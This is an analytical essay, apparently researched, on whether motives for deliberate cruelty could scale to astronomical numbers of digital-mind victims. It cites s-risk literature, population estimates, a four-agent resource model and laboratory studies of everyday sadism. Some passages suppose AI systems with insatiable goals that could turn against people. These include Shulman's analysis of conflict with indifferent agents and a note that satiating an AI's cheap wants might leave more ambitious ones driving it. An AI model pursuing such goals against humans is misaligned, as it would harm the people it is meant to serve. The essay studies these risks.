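# Whether motives for deliberate cruelty could scale to astronomical numbers of victims

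## What would it mean for deliberate cruelty to scale?

Deliberate cruelty is the infliction of suffering by someone who wants that suffering to occur, whether for its own sake, as punishment or to carry out a threat. People have tortured, persecuted and taken revenge throughout recorded history. Since the mid-2010s, a small literature has also developed on an unprecedented kind of cruelty, in which a ruler, a movement or an artificial agent would inflict suffering on billions or trillions of victims, most of them minds running on computers. Many people find this far-fetched even if they accept that the technology is possible. They argue that cruel people want to hurt particular victims, soon have enough of it, and have other uses for their money.

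### Suffering risks

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines a suffering risk, or s-risk, as one whose bad outcome would be intense suffering in astronomical amounts, "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Most people accept that some fates are worse than death, such as long torture that ends in death, and Sotala and Gloor argue that a civilisation could likewise meet a fate worse than extinction. Most of its members would not have to suffer, because in a large enough population the torment of a small fraction could outweigh all the suffering from atrocities, abuse and natural causes in Earth's history.

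DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* uses an older definition, "suffering in cosmically significant amounts", and measures the suffering against the long-term future as a whole, whereas Sotala and Gloor measure it against Earth's past. The two standards lead to different conclusions once a civilisation spreads through space. A few trillion tormented minds would outnumber everyone who has ever lived but would be a tiny fraction of a galaxy full of people. Cruelty that met only the Earth-based standard would still far exceed anything on record, so that standard is the natural one for asking whether a cruel motive could grow that large.

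### Wanted suffering and by-product suffering

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts these outcomes by cause. In an agential s-risk, the class that includes all deliberate cruelty, someone actively wants to do harm. In an incidental s-risk, suffering is a side effect of the most efficient way to reach some other goal, and the people in charge either do not care or will not accept a less efficient alternative. A natural s-risk involves no powerful agents, as when wild animals starve or fall ill.

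Factory farming is the usual example of by-product suffering. According to DiGiovanni, people killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat from 1970 onwards, and about 70 billion a year by 2020. Baumann does not count even this as an s-risk, because the term requires suffering several orders of magnitude above today's. The number rose because people bought more meat, which required no wish to harm animals. By-product suffering can keep growing as long as the trade behind it grows, whereas cruelty reaches more victims only if somebody wants more victims.

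Slavery involved both deliberate cruelty and suffering that was a by-product of other aims. DiGiovanni classes most of the suffering of enslaved people as a by-product, because slaveholders wanted labour and gave the workers' misery no moral weight, but makes an exception for corporal punishment. An overseer who whipped a worker wanted to cause pain, as a penalty and as a warning to the others, so the whipping would count as deliberate cruelty.

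The distinction also matters for forecasting. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* starts from the steep fall in deaths from infectious disease and starvation since 1800. It argues that as technology lets people prevent more of the harms they do not want, outcomes should depend more on what powerful people do want, and intentional harm could eventually outweigh accidental harm. The historical record supports this for humans but not for farmed animals, whose suffering grew with the same technology because the people who controlled it did not mind. DiGiovanni takes agential s-risks seriously but thinks any given agent is unlikely to have the goal of creating suffering.

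### Motives for cruelty

Sadism is wanting others to suffer because one finds their suffering pleasing or satisfying. An interrogator who keeps beating a prisoner after the confession because he enjoys it is being sadistic. Some writers on s-risks use the word more broadly, for any desire for suffering as an end in itself. Their definition includes a person who wants a murderer to suffer because the murderer deserves it, even if the thought brings no pleasure. The narrow sense is more useful for asking how cruelty scales, because pleasure and a sense of justice may change very differently as the number of victims grows.

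Spite is an intrinsic wish to frustrate what others want, whether or not they suffer as a result. For example, a man acts from spite if he cuts down a tree on his own land because the family next door loves its shade.

Retributivism holds that wrongdoers deserve punishment and that punishing them is good in itself. A mother may want her son's killer to suffer in prison even though he is too old to hurt anyone again and no other criminal will hear of it. DiGiovanni notes that few people want suffering to increase indiscriminately, but many feel that those who break basic moral rules deserve to suffer more than deterrence or rehabilitation requires. If any cruel motive has broad popular support, it is probably retribution.

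A threat is a commitment to cause harm unless another party complies. A kidnapper who does not get his ransom cuts off the hostage's finger so that the next family will believe him. He would rather have had the money and does not want the pain for its own sake, but he inflicts it on purpose.

In practice these motives mix. Baumann expects extreme conflict to strengthen sadism, tribal hatred and vengefulness together. Ideological fanaticism combines absolute certainty, hatred of an out-group and readiness to use any violence. It is driven largely by the wish to punish, because its followers believe that a whole class of people is evil and deserves whatever is done to it.

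### Digital minds

There are far fewer than a trillion humans, so the astronomical numbers come from digital minds, which are minds that run on a computer, whether copied from a human brain or built from scratch. The worry about astronomical cruelty assumes that these minds could suffer and that they would be cheap to run. People dispute both assumptions. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts, whose median estimate was a 90% chance that a computer system could in principle have subjective experience, though the sample probably leaned towards people who already took the subject seriously. Anyone who rejects either assumption has little reason to fear astronomical cruelty in this form.

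Given those assumptions, cruelty could scale because software can be copied and run quickly. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that anyone with enough hardware can copy a program exactly and quickly, so digital minds could achieve in a fraction of one human lifetime the population growth that takes humans centuries. Computer clocks also tick millions of times faster than human neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than people. At a thousandfold speed, thirty years of experience would pass in about eleven days.

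However, running a mind faster does not reduce the resources needed for each year of suffering, because doubling its speed takes close to twice the hardware, at least until the hardware nears its technical limits. A fast mind has more experience each day but uses about the same resources per year lived. Digital minds would save resources because they need no food, housing or medicine. As an illustration, Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month might sustain ten digital minds for a year, which would be a 120-fold difference.

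A digital mind also need not age or fall ill. Human victims eventually die, but a digital victim could go on suffering for as long as someone supplied power. Shulman and Bostrom, however, expect economic pressure to lead to frequent deletion of minds that no longer cover their running costs, so endless torment would require someone willing to pay for it. They add that engineered minds might feel misery outside the human range, in which case counting victims would understate the harm.

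### How many victims

In January 2022 a court in Koblenz, Germany, found Anwar Raslan guilty as an accomplice to 4,000 cases of torture and 27 murders. Raslan had headed the investigations division of a Syrian intelligence branch in Damascus, according to the trial reports of the Syria Justice and Accountability Centre. The prosecution's case covered April 2011 to September 2012, ABC News reported in *German court rejects a former Syrian secret police officer's appeal*. Few individuals can have personally tortured 4,000 people in a year and a half, so this toll was the work of a department and its chief.

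The Khmer Rouge prison S-21 in Cambodia killed about three times as many. Its head, Kaing Guek Eav, known as Duch, oversaw the execution of at least 12,272 people in just over three years, most of whom were tortured first. The ECCC (2012), the UN-backed tribunal that tried him, confirmed the figure on appeal. The death toll for the whole regime was nearly 2 million, according to *Cambodia*, a news report on Duch's original conviction.

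The essay on fanaticism gives a wider count, listing 116 episodes of intentional mass killing since 1800 with more than 100,000 deaths each. Together they killed 266 million people, 181 million of them in the ten worst episodes. Leader Maynard (2022), in *Ideology and Mass Killing*, gives a range of 80 to 200 million deaths since the start of the twentieth century. Deaths are a rough measure of cruelty, because many killers wanted their victims gone but had no interest in their pain, and death tolls leave out people who survived torture and camps.

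Forecasts for the coming decades do not go far beyond such numbers. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, expects there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. Shiller counts systems by observable traits such as stable goals, personality and general intelligence, and leaves open whether they feel anything. The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey, who were considering minds that can feel, gave a median estimate that digital minds would match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one.

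The astronomical numbers come from estimates of how many minds a planet, a star or a galaxy could support. About 100 billion people have lived so far. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, estimates that Earth alone could hold 140 trillion digital minds. He takes 1% of the roughly 170,000 terawatts of sunlight that reach the planet and divides it by the power one mind needs. He gives that power as 20 watts in the text, about what a human brain uses, but divides by 12 in the footnote. Dividing by 20 would give 85 trillion, a small difference for such a rough estimate. The same method gives the larger figures below, where 10¹⁴ means a 1 followed by fourteen zeros.

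| Region settled | Lives per century without digital minds | Lives per century with digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Solar System | 10¹⁹ | 10²³ |
| Milky Way | 10²⁵ | 10³⁴ |

The Milky Way figure without digital minds looks wrong. Newberry multiplies the Solar System figure by the number of stars, about 10¹¹, which should give 10³⁰. With that correction, digital minds increase the population about ten-thousandfold in every row. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use the same table in *The case for strong longtermism* and give two reasons to expect such an increase: digital minds could travel between stars more easily than biological ones, and more of them could live around each star.

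These figures describe how many people could live, and nobody can say how many will. Newberry's expected total of about 10³⁰ future lives depends heavily on the largest scenarios because it averages over possibilities of very unequal size. But in Newberry's model, an imagined sceptic who gives humanity a 1 in 10,000 chance of settling the Solar System, no chance of going further, and a trillionth of its resources for digital minds still gets 10²⁸ future lives.

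The 266 million total deaths in the list of mass killings are about 66,000 times Raslan's 4,000. Newberry's digital population for a single planet is about 500,000 times that total. Even on a logarithmic scale, history covers less than half of the distance from Raslan's 4,000 to Newberry's figure, and any claim about how cruel motives behave beyond that range is an extrapolation.

### Resources, share and cost

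The number of victims that a cruel motive claims is the product of three factors:

victims = resources held by people with the motive × share of those resources they spend on it × victims that each unit of resources supports

The last factor was small in the past. Duch had to train, order and supervise a staff, as the ECCC noted in weighing his guilt, and he needed cells and guards for every prisoner. Digital minds that take few resources to run would raise this factor enormously. Suppose a cruel ruler controls a millionth of the Sun's output, about 10²⁰ watts on Newberry's rounding, and spends a millionth of that on tormenting digital minds that need 20 watts each. He would have 5 trillion victims, about fifty times the number of people who have ever lived.

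Technology determines how many victims a unit of resources can support, and politics largely determines who holds the resources. The motive determines what share of them is spent on cruelty, and whether deliberate cruelty could scale is chiefly a question about that share. If the ruler always spends a millionth of the regime's resources on cruelty, the number of victims grows in proportion to its wealth. Such a motive is scope-sensitive, meaning that someone who has it cares more about larger numbers, roughly in proportion. If the ruler wants only a million victims, the project takes 20 megawatts, and a thousandfold increase in wealth adds no victims, because a million is the motive's satiation point.

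Many motives may fall between these cases. For example, if the share of a ruler's wealth that goes to cruelty falls to a tenth with every hundredfold increase in wealth, the number of victims still rises tenfold each time. Evidence that a cruel motive weakens as people indulge it is therefore not enough to show that it stops. Shiller similarly forecasts that the number of digital minds in general will depend mostly on how many of them people want, and that computing power is unlikely to be the main limit.

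## Why might a cruel motive stop growing as resources grow?

The usual argument that cruelty would not scale to astronomical numbers of victims combines three claims: that cruel motives are directed at particular victims, that they can be satiated, and that other goals compete for the same resources. Any one of these could be true without the other two, and each would limit the number of victims in a different way.

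### Particular victims

Probably the fullest statement of the optimistic view is Brauner and Grosse-Holz's essay *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, on whether a future with humanity in it would be better than one without. Much of their answer depends on what future agents will want for others. These agents might share the values that people today would hold after careful reflection, care about quite different things, or see value exactly where people today see harm. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think exact opposition should be rare because so many preferences are possible. Their example is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine that wants only paperclips. It would be dangerous, but it would have no particular aversion to flourishing life, just as people have no particular aversion to paperclips.

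That argument suits arbitrary minds better than human ones, because sadism, hatred and vengefulness already exist in people, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge. For humans, they instead observe that, other things being equal, most people would prefer all humans or animals to be happy, while fewer have a general preference for suffering. Human ill will is usually directed at particular targets. Brauner and Grosse-Holz describe a war in which one side comes to hate the other so much that it wants the enemy to suffer even when the suffering brings no advantage. That hatred gives a soldier no reason to torment strangers on another planet, and he may have no enemies left while he still has the means to harm many more people.

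At least one researcher who studies how to keep power away from sadistic agents thinks it very unlikely, by default, that any agent would create suffering on an astronomical scale out of sadism. He also worries that drawing attention to the possibility could make it more likely.

These claims are mostly about how many agents would have the motive, and they leave open how far it would grow in an agent who had it. A preference that one person in a million holds could still matter if that person ruled a solar system. Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves expect most of the harm across possible futures to occur in futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents.

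A cruel motive is limited by the number of people it concerns. A man who wants revenge on his brother's killer has one target. The limit is less firm when someone hates a group such as "traitors", because the number of people who fit that description can grow with the population or with the hater's suspicions. The limit is also uncertain when the enemy is a digital mind, which can be copied. Nobody knows whether someone who hated the original would want a million copies to suffer too, or would be satisfied after one had suffered.

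A limit on the number of victims prevents an s-risk only if something also limits how long they suffer. Suppose a tyrant wants only 10,000 people to suffer but wants it to last for a billion years of their experience. Together they would live through 10 trillion years of torment, about a century for every human being who has ever lived. If their minds ran a thousand times faster than normal, the billion years would pass in a million calendar years.

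### Satiation

A limited amount is enough to satisfy some wants. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page of online notes to a book about superintelligent AI, gives the example of oxygen. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but once he can breathe, he stops thinking about air and does not stockpile canisters. Wealth, pleasant experiences and the admiration of colleagues are harder to get enough of.

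Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, used a similar distinction to analyze conflict between humans and artificial agents that are indifferent to them. In his analysis, such an agent chooses between aggression and cooperation by comparing what it expects to get from each, allowing for the chance that aggression fails. If people could satisfy the agent's demands with few resources, it would have little left to gain by fighting. Shulman therefore suggested building systems with such demands if nobody can make AI robustly safe.

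The distinction carries over to cruelty, and the optimistic view needs most cruel motives to have a satiation point.

Cruel motives that depend on pleasure might stop growing because pleasure may have evolved to wear off. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest, in a footnote that credits the idea to Carl Shulman, that boredom and satiation keep animals from exploiting their own reward systems. An animal that never tired of eating would keep eating food it had no use for, and would leave fewer offspring than one that got bored. If a sadist's pleasure depends on the same mechanisms, it should wear off too. Brauner and Grosse-Holz are discussing pleasure in general, so applying the idea to cruelty is a further inference, and experiments on people are directly relevant to it.

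Even if the inference holds, it offers little evidence about people who inflict suffering out of conviction, such as a judge who takes no pleasure in sentencing people but keeps doing it. It also concerns only minds shaped by natural selection. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that the evolutionary pressures behind animal pain and pleasure would not apply to designed digital minds, and a designed mind could lack boredom.

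In the same footnote, Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that pain needs less protection against this kind of exploitation. An animal has to be hurt before it can learn to relieve the pain, and finding a plant that relieves it is much harder than continuing to eat something pleasant. They think this may partly explain why pain seems easier to produce on demand than happiness. A tormentor's enjoyment could therefore fade while his victims' pain did not. If the victims were digital and electricity was cheap, he might lose interest and leave them running.

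### Other uses for the resources

Cruelty also uses resources that could serve other goals. A ruler who uses a power station's output to torment digital minds cannot use it to build ships, house followers or live in luxury. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect this to keep deliberate suffering small even in rather bad futures, where they think agents would be largely selfish or would pursue goals that have nothing to do with anyone's welfare. They expect most resources to go to those goals and very few to producing things that people today would regard as bad. They also expect few resources to go into strategic threats, such as creating suffering minds to blackmail altruists, because such uncooperative acts are bad for everyone.

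Unlike the claim about satiation, this argument holds even if the cruel motive is strong and lasting. A ruler could enjoy cruelty all his life and still prefer to use nearly all his resources for something else.

This argument depends on cruelty taking resources away from the ruler's other aims, but cruelty sometimes serves those aims. A regime that tortures prisoners partly to frighten everyone else gains obedience, which offsets some of the resources it uses. That offset is likely to shrink at astronomical numbers of victims, because a few thousand prisoners can terrify a country and it is hard to see what a trillion would add.

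### A model with four agents

A small model can illustrate how these limits behave as wealth grows, though nobody has measured a real agent's preferences in this form.

Suppose an agent has R units of resources, and each unit can support 1,000 victims. If the victims are digital minds that need 20 watts each, a unit is 20 kilowatts. A poor agent has R = 10⁶ units, or 20 gigawatts, roughly the output of twenty large nuclear reactors. A rich agent has R = 10¹² units, about an eighth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The agent spends c units on cruelty and the remaining x = R − c units on everything else, so it has n = 1,000c victims. It divides its resources to get the most value by its own standards. If it spends on both, the last unit spent on cruelty must be worth as much to it as the last unit spent on other things, because otherwise it could do better by moving a unit from one to the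 other.

One agent wants 10,000 victims and no more. It spends 10 units of resources on cruelty whether it is poor or rich, which is a hundred-thousandth of its resources in the poor case and a hundred-billionth in the rich case.

Another agent gets logarithmic value from both uses, so going from 10 victims to 100 is worth as much to it as going from a million to ten million. Its total value is a·ln(n) + b·ln(x), where n is the number of victims, x is the amount spent on everything else, and a and b are the weights it gives to each. If it spends c on cruelty and n is proportional to c, the last unit spent on cruelty is worth a/c and the last unit spent on everything else is worth b/x. The agent does best when these are equal, which happens when cruelty takes a fixed share of resources, a/(a + b). If that share is one millionth, the poor agent spends 1 unit and has 1,000 victims, while the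 rich agent spends a million units and has a billion.

In this second case the motive weakens greatly as victims are added. The billionth victim is worth only a millionth as much to the agent as the thousandth. The number of victims still rises with the agent's resources, because the value of an extra unit of everything else the agent wants has fallen by the same factor.

A third agent values every victim equally, at 1, and only its other uses of resources have logarithmic value, with a weight of 10⁹. Its total value is n + 10⁹·ln(x), where n is the number of victims and x is the number of units spent on other uses. A unit spent on cruelty is always worth 1,000 to this agent, while the last unit spent on other uses is worth 10⁹/x, which falls to 1,000 when x reaches a million. The agent therefore spends its first million units on other uses and everything beyond that on cruelty. The poor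 agent has no victims, and the rich agent has about 10¹⁵, or a thousand trillion.

The fourth agent reverses this arrangement. Cruelty has logarithmic value with a weight of 10, and each unit of other spending is always worth 1, so the total value is 10·ln(n) + x, where n is the number of victims and x is other spending. If the agent spends c units on cruelty, the last unit is worth 10/c, which falls to 1 when c is 10. At any level of wealth above 10 units, the agent therefore spends 10 units on cruelty and has 10,000 victims.

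The last column of the table shows what happens if technology improves so that each unit supports a million victims and not a thousand.

| Agent | Victims at 10⁶ units | Victims at 10¹² units | Victims at 10¹² units if victims are 1,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants 10,000 victims and no more | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Logarithmic value from cruelty and from everything else | 1,000 | 10⁹ | 10¹² |
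| Constant value per victim, logarithmic value from everything else | 0 | about 10¹⁵ | about 10¹⁸ |
| Logarithmic value from cruelty, constant value per unit of everything else | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10⁷ |

Someone who observed these four agents only while they were poor would misjudge them. The agent that ends with a thousand trillion victims had none when it was poor, so it would have looked the safest. The agent that wants exactly 10,000 victims and the one with an unlimited rival aim behave identically until harming each victim takes fewer resources. To tell the agents apart, an observer would have to see how their cruelty changes as they get richer and as the resources needed per victim fall. Their level of cruelty at any one time is little evidence of how it would respond to either change.

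### What puts a ceiling on the number

Diminishing returns do not cap the number of victims. An agent that spends a constant share of its wealth on cruelty has sharply diminishing returns, and its number of victims still grows a millionfold when its wealth does. A true satiation point does cap the number, because beyond it another victim adds nothing to the agent's satisfaction. But a sadist whose enjoyment approaches a maximum without ever reaching it still gains a little from each additional victim, so he will use his spare resources for more victims if he has nothing better to do with them.

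Competition from another aim can also cap the number of victims, but only if the value of each extra unit spent on that aim never falls below some minimum above zero, as with the agent that gets 1 from every unit. It is not enough that the other aim never satiates, because logarithmic value never runs out either, and the result depends on how quickly each use loses value. Suppose cruelty has logarithmic value, everything else is worth the square root of what the agent spends on it, and the weights lead the poor agent to spend 1 unit on cruelty. The rich agent would then spend 1,000 units on cruelty and have a million victims, which is a thousand times as many as the poor agent has, even though the share of its resources spent on cruelty is a thousand times smaller.

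Most ordinary wants, such as comfort, safety and luxury, weaken as a person gets more of them. Aims such as creating as many happy lives or settling as many stars as possible are more likely to keep competing with cruelty for resources, because the last unit spent on them achieves about as much as the first. The argument that other wants would limit cruelty is therefore weaker than it first appears for an ordinary selfish tyrant, who may have plenty of other things to spend a million units on but very little left to want by the time he has a trillion.

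*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* argues that an AI with even one insatiable want is insatiable overall, because it will prefer to spend all its leftover resources on that want. It also argues that the more complicated an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one of them is hard or impossible to satisfy fully. The effect on cruelty depends on which want is insatiable. Cruelty stays small if it is the wish to explore, but if it is the wish for suffering, the agent behaves like the one with a thousand trillion victims.

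The same reasoning applies when one agent has several cruel motives. A dictator might tire of watching people suffer after a few thousand victims but also believe that everyone guilty of a certain crime deserves to suffer. The second motive could then lead him to seek more victims after the first was satisfied. A sceptic who claims that he would stop would need to show that each of his cruel motives stops, or that some rival aim outlasts them all.

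A goal that seems limited can also be open-ended in practice. According to the same page, an agent might never be certain it has achieved its goal, and would then keep using resources to raise its confidence by tiny amounts. A persecutor who wants to punish every traitor could in principle finish, but he may never feel sure that he has found the last one, and every new suspect is another victim.

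Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes satiating AI systems' wants when doing so takes few resources. For instance, an AI that wanted positive reinforcement for its behaviour would be fairly easy to satisfy. But the paper also warns that satisfying these wants could in some circumstances leave the AI mainly motivated by more ambitious ones. A cruel person who was satiated with one kind of victim might likewise turn to a larger project, though whether people do this is a question for psychology.

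### Cheaper victims and more agents

The number of victims depends on the resources needed per victim as well as on the agent's wealth. The agent with an unlimited rival aim still devotes 10 units to cruelty when each victim takes a thousandth as much, so there are a thousand times as many victims. If the value of each additional victim diminished more slowly than it does with logarithmic value, the agent would also devote more resources to cruelty as victims took less. With square-root value, the same thousandfold reduction would turn 10,000 victims into 10 billion. Of the two ways to stop the number growing with wealth, only a satiation point also stops it growing as each victim takes fewer resources.

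Agents who wanted to produce suffering could design minds for it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think such minds might produce conscious experience orders of magnitude more efficiently than minds designed for work. They note for comparison that the human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, that only a fraction of this supports conscious experience, and that only a fraction of that goes to the most intense moments. Much the same resources could therefore produce far more suffering, even if the number of victims stayed the same.

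Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that rules against harming others increase the resources cruelty requires. They expect that if 5% of a society wanted to make some powerless group suffer and 95% objected, in many kinds of society fewer than 5% would do it. In the model, if each victim takes ten times the resources, every agent harms a tenth as many people, except the one that wants exactly 10,000 victims, which spends more. For the agent that values every victim equally, a tenth is still about a hundred trillion victims.

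Opportunity cost therefore limits the share of resources that goes to cruelty more reliably than it limits the number of victims. The rich agent that spends only a millionth of its resources on cruelty still has a billion victims, nearly four times the 266 million deaths in the large mass killings since 1800. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume a much larger share. In one of their rough calculations, future agents spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on opposite ones, a ratio they call a wild guess.

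Finally, a satiation point limits each agent separately, so the total number of victims would still grow with the population even if every sadist stopped where the optimistic view predicts. Newberry's estimate for Earth alone was 140 trillion digital minds. If one in a billion of them were a sadist who had the means to reach 10,000 victims and stopped there, 140,000 sadists would have 1.4 billion victims in total.

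## Does the pleasure of hurting others wear off?

Psychologists have come closer to measuring satiation than any other limit on cruelty, because they can give people a chance to hurt someone, watch what they do and ask how they feel. Most of this work concerns sadism in the narrow sense, so the results may not apply to people who punish or take revenge out of conviction.

A pleasure can fade within minutes and return the next week, or it can weaken permanently. Only permanent fading could limit the number of victims, and nearly all the evidence is about temporary fading.

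### Insects and noise blasts

Research on sadism long concentrated on sexual fetishes and violent criminals. Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, looked for a milder form in psychology students. In their first experiment, 71 students believed they were in a study of tolerance for unpleasant jobs. Each chose between killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets and enduring the pain of ice water. Students who chose to kill received a modified coffee grinder and three live pill bugs in cups labelled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. They had to drop the bugs in, force down the lid and grind them. A hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades, so none was harmed.

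About 27% of the students chose to kill, and the same share chose to help. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on a sadism questionnaire, with items such as "Hurting people is exciting", had 2.1 times the odds of choosing to kill. That estimate is imprecise, and the effect was not statistically significant without controls for gender and fear of bugs.

Afterwards the students rated how happy, excited and aroused they felt. Among students with high sadism scores, those who had killed bugs reported more pleasure than those who had not, but there was no such difference among students with low scores. Pleasure also rose with the number of bugs killed (regression coefficient 0.81, p = 0.008), whereas satiation would make it fall. But nobody could kill more than three, and the students decided when to stop, so those who enjoyed killing the first bug may have been the ones who went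 on to kill a second.

Sadistic students who avoided killing bugs reported especially little pleasure. Buckels and colleagues suggest that sadists may use cruelty to make up for feeling little enjoyment in everyday life. If so, the motive would return whenever their mood was low.

In the second experiment, another 71 students played a computer game against a fictitious opponent, whom they believed to be a student in another room. On each round the winner could blast the loser with white noise, at a level from 0 to 10 and for up to five seconds. The opponent always chose 0. Of the students, 32 could blast the opponent whenever they won. The other 39 had to earn each blast by counting how often a particular letter appeared in paragraphs of nonsense text.

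Sadism correlated at 0.57 with the strength of the free blasts and at 0.40 with the number of times students did the counting task to earn a blast. Psychopathy, a trait marked by callousness and impulsiveness, correlated at 0.62 with the free blasts but only 0.22 with the counting. Sadistic students also tended to increase the noise once they saw that the opponent would not retaliate. The counting task tests opportunity cost on a small scale, since students gave up time and effort to hurt a stranger. However, after the researchers controlled for psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people), the link between sadism and working for a blast was only marginally significant (p = 0.08).

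### Mood during and after

*Sadism and Aggressive Behavior* (Chester, DeWall and Enjaian, 2019) reports eight studies with 2,255 people. Some participants chose how loudly and for how long to play harsh noise into another person's headphones, and others chose how much hot sauce to give someone who hated spicy food. The more sadistic participants were more aggressive, whether or not the other person had provoked them. They also felt more pleasure during the act, and this pleasure accounted for much of the link between sadism and aggression.

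In an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Chester writes that sadistic participants reported no afterglow and more sadness and anger afterward. He compares the pattern to drinking and binge eating. People who depend on alcohol may treat a hangover with another drink, and he thinks sadists might respond to their low mood by looking for another victim. The studies measured the low mood, but the search for another victim is Chester's conjecture.

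Other research does support the idea that a short-lived pleasure leads to further aggression. *Aggression's Longitudinal Links With Forecasted (and Felt) Aggressive Pleasure* (2026) followed 469 undergraduates through three rounds. In each, they predicted how pleasant aggression would feel, committed an aggressive act and reported how it had felt. The better it felt in one round, the more aggressive they were in the next. In five online experiments with 4,607 people, described in *Affective Prediction Errors in Persistence and Escalation of Aggression*, participants often persisted with or stepped up actions that had felt better than they expected, especially aggressive ones.

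Learning of this kind might level off. Once the pleasure is no longer better than a sadist expects, they have less reason to step up the harm, but they could still go on hurting people at the same rate. Expectations may also be slow to catch up, since the undergraduates' forecasts in *Aggression's Longitudinal Links with Forecasted (and Felt) Aggressive Pleasure* were broadly inaccurate.

### The opponent-process account

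Baumeister and Campbell (1999), in *The Intrinsic Appeal of Evil*, separate sadism from two other attractions of violence: thrills that relieve boredom, and attacks on someone who has threatened one's self-image. For sadism they suggest an opponent-process model, like the one Solomon (1980) had set out for emotions in general in *The Opponent-Process Theory of Acquired Motivation*. In this type of model, an event produces a first reaction, and the body then produces an opposite one that outlasts the event. If the event happens often, the first reaction weakens and the opposite one grows.

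The theory suggests how a person could acquire a taste for cruelty. A guard who beats a prisoner for the first time feels revulsion. His body counteracts the distress, and when the beating ends, the counter-reaction remains for a while as relief or mild euphoria. Over many beatings, the revulsion fades and the pleasant after-feeling grows stronger, so he finds each new beating more attractive and may begin to look for prisoners to beat. The pleasure of a single beating presumably approaches some maximum, but the theory gives no reason for him to stop wanting more.

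Chester, DeWall and Enjaian found the reverse order, with pleasure during the act and bad feeling after it. Solomon's theory also covers that pattern, which resembles drug use. With repetition, the pleasure of each act should weaken and the low mood that follows should deepen. A sadist might then give up cruelty because it no longer pleased him, or he might increase it, as many addicts increase their dose.

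The two patterns may occur in different people, or in one person at different stages. Some sadists may have little distress to react against from the start. *Blunted startle reactivity in everyday sadism and psychopathy* links sadistic traits to a weaker startle reflex, the involuntary flinch at something sudden, but a single measurement cannot show whether the weaker reflex is a lifelong trait or an effect of practice.

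### Does killing lead to more killing?

Andy Martens and colleagues invented the bug-killing task that Buckels and colleagues adapted. A stopper in the machine's tube kept the bugs out of the grinder, and torn paper imitated the sound of crushing, according to Improbable Research's *Dr. Martens' Extermination Machine* (2012). In *Killing Begets Killing* (2007), Martens and colleagues told participants to start by grinding either one bug or five. Those who started with five went on to put more bugs into the machine. *Does Killing Beget Killing?*, a Macmillan textbook figure, attributes this to self-justification, in which participants made their first killings seem acceptable by continuing. *Sadism and Personality Disorders*, a review by Lobbestael, Slaoui and Gollwitzer (2023), adds that more initial killing also led to more favourable changes in mood.

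An instruction to kill five bugs might also have made killing seem more permissible. To rule this out, Martens and Kosloff gave everyone the same instructions and compared two 12-second rounds (*Evidence that Killing Escalates Within‐Subjects in a Bug‐Killing Paradigm*, 2012). Participants who believed the killing was real put more bugs into the grinder in the second round. Those who knew it was a simulation did not, so practice with the machine cannot explain the increase.

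Jarrett (2012), in *How killing begets more killing (of bugs)*, quotes Jean-Baptiste Murangira, a killer from Rwanda, who recalled that killing was compulsory at first but "afterwards, we got used to it". He and the others eventually killed without needing orders or fines to make them do it. Murangira was describing habit in an organised massacre, and it is unclear from this account whether he enjoyed the killing.

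Lobbestael and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which participants who were given a negative attitude to bugs killed more of them than participants with a positive attitude, but enjoyed it no more. If people can kill more without enjoying it more, they may not kill less when the enjoyment fades.

Boredom can also counteract satiation. In experiments described in the same review, boredom made people more likely to grind up worms and destroy other participants' payments, but only if they scored high on sadism. So although people might hurt others less if they got bored with cruelty itself, boredom with everything else could make cruelty more attractive. A ruler who had tired of every luxury might be especially prone to it.

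### How far the laboratory evidence reaches

A noise blast lasts a few seconds, does minor harm and has one victim. Experiments using such blasts can help show whether a sadist's pleasure depends on the victim's suffering, and how soon his mood drops afterwards. They give almost no information about whether he would tire of cruelty after a thousand acts, and none about whether he would prefer a thousand victims to one, because none of these experiments offered that choice. Most participants were students, and Lobbestael and colleagues warn that people who score high on sadism questionnaires do not always behave sadistically when they get the chance.

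Estimates of how many people enjoy cruelty depend heavily on the question asked. The review estimates that about 7% of students show everyday sadism, which may be too low because people dislike admitting to it, and that 2–5% of people get sexual gratification from inflicting pain. *Those who (enjoy to) hurt* (Lobbestael, Wolf, Gollwitzer and Baumeister, 2024) measured the pleasure of 120 people before and after hurting. Dolan (2025) reports in *New psychology study shows how a dark trait predicts a disturbing kind* that about 11% felt more pleasure after grinding bugs and 20% after blasting a person with noise. Some of those increases may have been relief or chance variation.

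None of these figures describe people who commit atrocities, and the review gives no estimate for them. The share who enjoy hurting others could be higher than among students, because sadists may volunteer for such work and others may come to enjoy it. It could also be about the same, if commanders mostly use whoever is available. If the share is small, people with other motives do most of the harm in an organised atrocity, and their cruelty would not depend on whether the pleasure lasts.

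### The gaps between murders

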